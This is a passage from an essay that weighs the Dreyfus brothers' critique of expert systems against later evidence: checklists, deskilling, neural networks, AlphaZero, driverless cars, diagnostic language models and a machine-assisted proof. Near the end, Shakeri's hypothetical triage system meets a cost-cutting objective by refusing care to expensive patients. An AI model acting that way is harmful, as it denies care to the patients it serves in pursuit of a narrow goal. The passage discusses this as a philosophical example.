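Gobet and Chassy also doubt that the five stages exist as separate steps. People can be expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The brothers accept that a person's level may vary from problem to problem, but then it is unclear what reaching a stage means. Skill also does not always move from the abstract to the concrete, as the brothers' model requires it to. Physics experts sort problems by their underlying principles, while novices sort them by surface details.

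These objections do limited damage to the argument against expert systems, which depends on how experts work and not on how they became experts. A more serious objection is to the claim that experts can recall only the rules they learned as beginners. The philosophers Montero and Evans, whose view Gobet discusses alongside the brothers', think that chess experts consciously follow rules, including highly specialised ones that no beginner learns, such as where White should put a particular rook during a certain kind of pawn attack in a certain variation of the Queen's Gambit.

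Yet Montero and Evans also say that games between grandmasters are decided by the moments when a player breaks such a rule. Knowledge engineers had the same problem when their specialists kept adding exceptions. A program with all the specialised rules would perform well above "at best competent", but it might still lose to the people who supplied them.

### When intuition deserves trust

The brothers and their critics also disagree about whether rules help or harm the people who have to use them. The answer depends partly on how good the intuition is that a rule would override. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who chose a course of action without comparing alternatives, and he had spent much of his career encouraging people to rely on expert intuition. Daniel Kahneman had studied how confident judgments go wrong. When they compared their views in 2009, they agreed that expert intuition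 can be trusted only if the environment is predictable enough to have regularities and the expert has had a proper chance to learn them. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the judgment is correct.

Chess fully meets the first condition, but players don't always meet the second. Gobet and Chassy report that in the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treat as elementary, even world-class grandmasters took on average four times longer to win than perfect play required, and in many cases would only have drawn. A likely reason is that the ending seldom arises, so players get little practice at it.

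The brothers' ballistics expert may have a worse version of the same problem. Experience can improve his judgment only if he finds out whether his matches were right, and a conviction may rest on his own testimony, in which case it doesn't independently confirm the match.

Clinicians also get late or no feedback on many of their predictions about patients. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing clinicians' judgments with statistical formulas in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest they did about equally well, and the overall pattern held for experienced clinicians too.

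This counts against the view that following rules keeps a person below the expert level. A formula is a very simple rule that ignores nearly everything about the patient. But researchers usually derive such formulas from records of what happened to earlier patients, not from interviews with specialists, so the brothers' forecast about rules taken from experts does not cover them. Someone also has to supply the findings, as with MYCIN, and that may take an expert.

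### Checklists

Klein respected intuition without opposing procedures. In Edge's *Insight* (2011), he calls checklists "extremely valuable" and says he would not want to fly with pilots who had forgotten theirs.

Alex Haynes and colleagues tested a 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. Staff had to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5 percent of patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist to 0.8 percent afterwards, and complications fell from 11 percent to 7 percent. The researchers did not randomly assign hospitals to use the checklist, so other changes made at the same time could have contributed.

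Ontario then told its hospitals to adopt checklists, and David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it, at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed. These results are compatible with a modest benefit, but not with anything close to the halving of deaths in the first study. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and staff required by the government to use a checklist may not use it the way the volunteers in the first study did.

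Neither study found that the checklist made surgeons worse, though one would expect it to if rules interfered with expert performance. But a surgical checklist catches lapses in routine, which experts have as well as beginners, and doesn't tell a surgeon how to operate. It also works when nobody has noticed that anything is wrong, whereas the deliberation the brothers describe depends on an expert sensing that the situation is not normal. Vidulich and Tsang note that the pilots of Asiana flight 214 had 26,000 flying hours between them and still failed to recognise that their approach was outside the safety limits.

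### Losing a skill by not using it

The brothers warned that people in bureaucratic societies stop exercising their judgment and eventually lose it. This happens slowly, so a checklist trial that lasts a few months could easily miss it. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI program that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at the examinations that doctors carried out without the program, in the three months before and after it was introduced.

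Before the doctors began using the program, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the program caused the drop, it weakened an established skill within months.

The study was observational, and the patients whom doctors examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The doctors may also have been less attentive when the program was off, without having lost any skill. The program they had come to rely on was trained on images and was not a set of written rules. Still, the result fits better than anything in the checklist studies with the brothers' fear about experts who stop using their own judgment.

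## Machines that learn from examples

The brothers' 2005 claim covers only programs whose rules people have written. They were more hesitant about neural networks, whose behaviour comes from adjustable numerical connections rather than written rules about the task. A designer usually trains a network by giving it many inputs, each paired with the right output. A learning procedure then adjusts the connections until the network's own outputs match the right ones.

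In the late 1980s the Dreyfus brothers defended this approach in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. Frank Rosenblatt had built networks that could tell simple patterns apart in the 1950s, but Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert attacked them in a 1969 book, and until the 1980s most funding went to programs that manipulate symbols. The brothers pointed out that the book's proofs applied only to networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. They liked the idea of a machine that behaves intelligently without a theory of its subject, because they thought people did the same. But they doubted that the approach would make much progress, and wrote that neural network modelling "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail".

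### Why they expected networks to generalise badly

Dreyfus and Dreyfus worried mainly about cases that were not in a network's training data. In their 1992 paper, they recount what they call a legend about an army that trained a network to spot tanks half hidden among trees. The network did well even on photographs not used in training, but failed completely on a new set taken later. The original photographs with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows instead of tanks.

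The brothers thought the problem applied to networks in general, because a network has so many connections that even tens of thousands of cases do not determine them all. Two networks that started with different connections could agree on every training case and disagree completely about the next one, which would leave little reason to trust either. Human experts mostly agree, although no two of them have had the same experience. The brothers attributed this agreement to schooling, in which experts all start with similar rules and concepts that continue to affect the brain after the experts stop using them. They concluded that a network should learn the concepts of its field first and the cases afterwards.

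The Dreyfus brothers saw no theoretical reason why networks that learn from examples could not master an isolated domain such as chess, though they called the practical problems "immense". They saw no grounds for optimism about general artificial intelligence in the next century.

The argument starts from a questionable premise. Any two of the specialists who graded MYCIN's prescriptions disagreed about roughly four in ten of them, even though all of the specialists had medical training.

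In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, which opens with the same argument as his 2002 paper *Intelligence without representation*, Hubert Dreyfus added that people generalise alike because they have similar bodies. A network has no up or down, no front or back, and no emotional response to failure. He thought the odds were "overwhelming" that it would miss the similarities we see and strike us as hopelessly stupid.

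### Learning from reward

Stuart Dreyfus took a particular interest in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for good outcomes. He drew on it in a 2004 paper, *Totally Model-Free Learned Skillful Coping*. *Neuroscience and operations research* (Dreyfus, 2010) describes how he thought it explained human skill.

The difficulty with learning from results is knowing what to blame. A backgammon player who loses has made dozens of moves, and most of them may have been fine. The method gets round this by learning two things at once. An "actor" chooses the moves, and a "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come from each position. After every move the system calculates

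δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the critic's estimate before the move, V(s′) its estimate afterwards, and r any reward received on the way. Suppose the critic gave the player a 50 percent chance of winning before the move and 60 percent after it, with no reward yet. Then δ = 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The system raises its estimate of the earlier position a little and makes the actor more likely to choose that move there again. It never has to work out how the opponent thinks or what the odds of the dice are. Stuart Dreyfus (2014), in *System 0*, cites a program by Gerald Tesauro that learned backgammon this way, purely by playing itself, and came to play as well as the best people in the world.

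He believed that the brain does something similar, with dopamine as the reward signal, in areas separate from those that store facts and events. People with amnesia have learned to read mirror-reversed text while forgetting the lessons, and some patients with Parkinson's disease have lost skills while keeping their memories. If he is right, knowledge engineers were asking experts to recall skills that are not stored where facts and events are. He added that an expert pressed for rules will probably invent a more sophisticated version of the beginner's procedure. That fits MYCIN's specialists better than the brothers' older claim that experts can only recall beginners' rules, but it doesn't explain why the rules the specialists supplied worked rather well.

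The theory also weakens the brothers' claim that learners must be elated by success and shaken by failure to get past competence. In the equation, a single number takes the place of these emotions. People may need emotions to get that signal into the brain, but this does not mean that a program needs them.

### The desert race

Neural networks were not an obvious choice in 2005. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, simpler learning methods had outperformed them in the 1990s, and their revival began in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues found a better way to choose the starting connections. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* dates the revival from 2005. Either way, learning from data was gaining ground, and it soon succeeded with the brothers' favourite example.

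DARPA, the US military's research agency, had offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross a long desert course in under ten hours. In 2004 the best entrant travelled 7.3 miles. In October 2005, five months after the brothers' article appeared, a car called Stanley completed all 132 miles in just under 6 hours 54 minutes, according to Stanford University, whose team built it. The team's leader, Sebastian Thrun, writes in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* that the car relied "massively" on machine learning and probabilistic modelling to interpret its sensors. The brothers had said that a driver learns to recognise a situation from examples and that no list of features can replace those examples, so Stanley's success, if anything, supported their argument. However, the course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, which made the driving easier.

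### Games without human teachers

In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, explains that AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to predict the winner. It learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, used no human games and learned everything but the rules by playing against themselves. AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same design. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it was stronger than the other programs in all three.

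This supports what the brothers said in 1992 about isolated domains. They were careful to call it a possibility, and around that time Tesauro was already showing that it could be done for backgammon.

Their advice about training turned out to be wrong for machines. AlphaZero needed the rules of chess, such as how a bishop moves, to play at all, but it began with none of the rules and concepts for playing well that the brothers had in mind, such as noticing a weak king side. Hsu reports that DeepMind found human knowledge of the game a handicap in training. A person would need several lifetimes to learn this way, so the brothers may still be right about how to teach people.

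However, AlphaZero is hardly an intuitive player in the Dreyfus brothers' sense. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searches 80,000 chess positions a second. That is far fewer than the 70 million searched by Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, but far more than the ten a minute that Gobet estimates for a human.

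A better candidate is the chess network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Researchers had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning from each position in ten million human games, then trained the network to predict those estimates. It plays the move with the best prediction, without searching ahead. It reached grandmaster level against humans and coped well with positions it had never seen.

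The Dreyfus brothers warned that different networks could give different answers to new cases. They also complained, fairly, that researchers trained many networks and publicised the one that did best on a set of test cases. Researchers can address this by trying that network on fresh cases. If it does well on those, it hardly matters that another network would have answered some of them differently. As the story of the tanks shows, the fresh cases have to come from a different day.

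The 2024 network got its judgment from a program that calculates, so it is not a pure example of the brothers' expert, who sees what to do without calculating. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Feigenbaum meant something close to this when he said that an expert's knowledge is "compiled", meaning that a slow, explicit procedure has become a fast one that nobody can read. The network does not show that people learn this way, but the brothers can no longer treat fast, wordless play as proof that no calculation lies behind it.

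### On the road, in the clinic and at the office

Driverless cars now carry passengers in ordinary traffic. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared the crash rate of its cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. The second figure has a wide margin of error because such crashes are rare.

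The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so the figures do not show that the cars would beat a careful driver. But the brothers' expert driver is just an experienced motorist whose foot lifts off the accelerator at the right moment, and many of the people in the comparison must fit that description. Waymo's cars also have detailed maps, laser sensors and remote staff who can provide guidance, so the result reflects the whole system, not only its trained networks.

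Success at games did not carry over to medicine at first. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Hsu reports that it then struggled with inconsistent health records and could not compare new patients with earlier ones. Language models, networks trained to predict text, have done much better. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The test-taker starts with a short description of the patient and has to ask for every further finding. Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed up to 85.5 percent of cases, compared with an average of 20 percent for 21 practising physicians.

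The doctors could not look anything up or consult a colleague, and the journal chooses its cases because they are baffling, so the 20 percent figure does not show how well doctors do in ordinary practice. Still, one objection to MYCIN does not apply here, because this system chose its own questions, while people had written down which ones MYCIN should ask and when. The part of the brothers' point that remains is that a person had still examined the patient and put the findings into words.

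The same general-purpose models also write software and do research, so it is hard to keep speaking of isolated domains. They are not yet uniformly expert. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Its staff graded the work by hand against that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, with Claude Fable 5.2 17 points higher. Epoch AI also found that on the research tasks the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The brothers would have seen the second weakness as a failure to reach their proficient stage.

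Even so, the Dreyfus brothers' remark about the next century has aged badly. They wrote only that their account gave no ground for optimism, which is weaker than predicting failure. But there are obvious grounds for optimism now, with about three quarters of the century left.

### Does a network follow rules?

A computer running a neural network does follow rules in one sense. It multiplies the inputs by the connection strengths, adds up the results and passes them on. But it would do the same arithmetic whether the network was playing chess or classifying X-rays, and none of those steps is about bishops or bacteria. MYCIN's rule about bacteroides is about bacteria, and a doctor can read, dispute and change it. The Dreyfus brothers denied that rules of that sort could capture expertise, so their argument isn't undermined by the fact that a computer runs networks by following instructions.

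A knowledge engineer might object that training does produce rules about bacteria, but in a form nobody can read. Dreyfus and Dreyfus anticipated this objection in their article on modelling the brain. They acknowledged that one could name the set of inputs that switches on each unit in a trained network, and redescribe the whole network in terms of these "highly abstract features". But they argued that the features would not amount to a theory of the subject, because most would match nothing in our vocabulary and teaching the network one more case could change them.

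This is a good answer to someone who wants to interview specialists, since he can't use rules that nobody can state. It is less reliable as a description of what happens inside networks. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied a chess network that, like the one trained on Stockfish's estimates, chooses a move without running a search program. They found that it represented the best move two turns ahead and relied on that information when choosing. The network had developed something like looking ahead during training, although nobody had programmed it to.

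The record therefore supports the brothers' narrow claim that rule-based systems cannot match experts. Researchers got machines to expert level in driving and diagnosis largely by training them on examples, after decades in which hand-written knowledge had not been enough. The brothers' broader claims have held up much less well. In the late 1980s they argued that a network which learned from its own experience would have to share our needs, desires and emotions and have a humanlike body. A driverless car resembles such a body in having a front and a back and moving forwards more easily than backwards, but a language model has no body. Hubert Dreyfus was right that a network must respond to the similarities that matter to people, but he does not seem to have considered that it could learn them from text written by people, who sort the world as creatures with bodies do.

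### Writing out the steps

Critics said early networks were poor at problems that take several steps. Researchers replied that they would solve this in time, which reminded the brothers of the excuses that researchers in symbol-manipulating AI had made twenty years before.

Part of the solution was to let the network write out its working before answering. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a large language model eight example problems before asking it to solve arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. It solved about 18 percent when the examples contained only answers, and about 57 percent when they also included the working and it wrote out its own. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer.

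Models do better when they write out explicit steps, which looks like calculative rationality, but the brothers thought that consciously applying rules returns an expert to the level of competence. They have a reasonable defence, because most of these problems are not routine for the model, and the brothers always allowed that experts reason in unfamiliar situations. Also, nobody has given the model a rule for choosing the next step, and it chooses each one in the same way that it does everything else.

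The two kinds of system have worked together in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

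Lean works entirely by rules, and those rules are enough to establish that a proof is correct. In practice they are not enough to find one. If they were, someone would have proved the Riemann hypothesis long before 2026. The brothers had remarked that even experts in logic grasp its operations by their similarities, and the division of labour in this proof fits that view. It fits less well with their opinion that combining the two approaches was premature. AlphaZero pairs a network with search, and so does Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the strongest chess engine. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. A hospital can check a prescription against a list of allergies, but no program can certify that a diagnosis is right.

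### Machines that do not care

Some of Hubert Dreyfus's successors accept that networks can do the work of experts but argue that they differ from people in other ways. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Heman Shakeri (2026) argues that deep learning escapes the objection to rules but has nothing at stake in what it does. He draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, as Dreyfus did. Heidegger held that people care how things turn out because their lives are finite. A network has no life to lose, so in Shakeri's view it can pursue an objective but cannot question whether the objective is worth pursuing. One of his examples is a medical triage system that is told to cut costs and does so by refusing care to expensive patients.

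Shakeri concedes that engineers can explain this failure as somebody choosing the wrong objective. He thinks this explanation is incomplete because a human administrator could at least feel that something was wrong. That may be true, but administrators have also cut costs this way, and current language models will often object to such a scheme if someone describes it. Shakeri could answer that the models object only because their training rewarded such replies. But then his argument would no longer be about what the system does, and a hospital that wants to know whether the system's diagnoses are right could ignore it.

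The Dreyfus brothers' argument is stronger on the question of who answers for mistakes. They wanted experts to take responsibility for their errors and to be changed by how bad it feels to make them. A company can retrain a network after it misses a tumour, and the next version may well miss fewer, but the network cannot be sorry or face the patient's family. Shakeri concludes that decisions with irreversible consequences need a person who can suffer from being wrong. That argument is about who should take responsibility for a decision, so it would hold even if the machine were right more often than the person.
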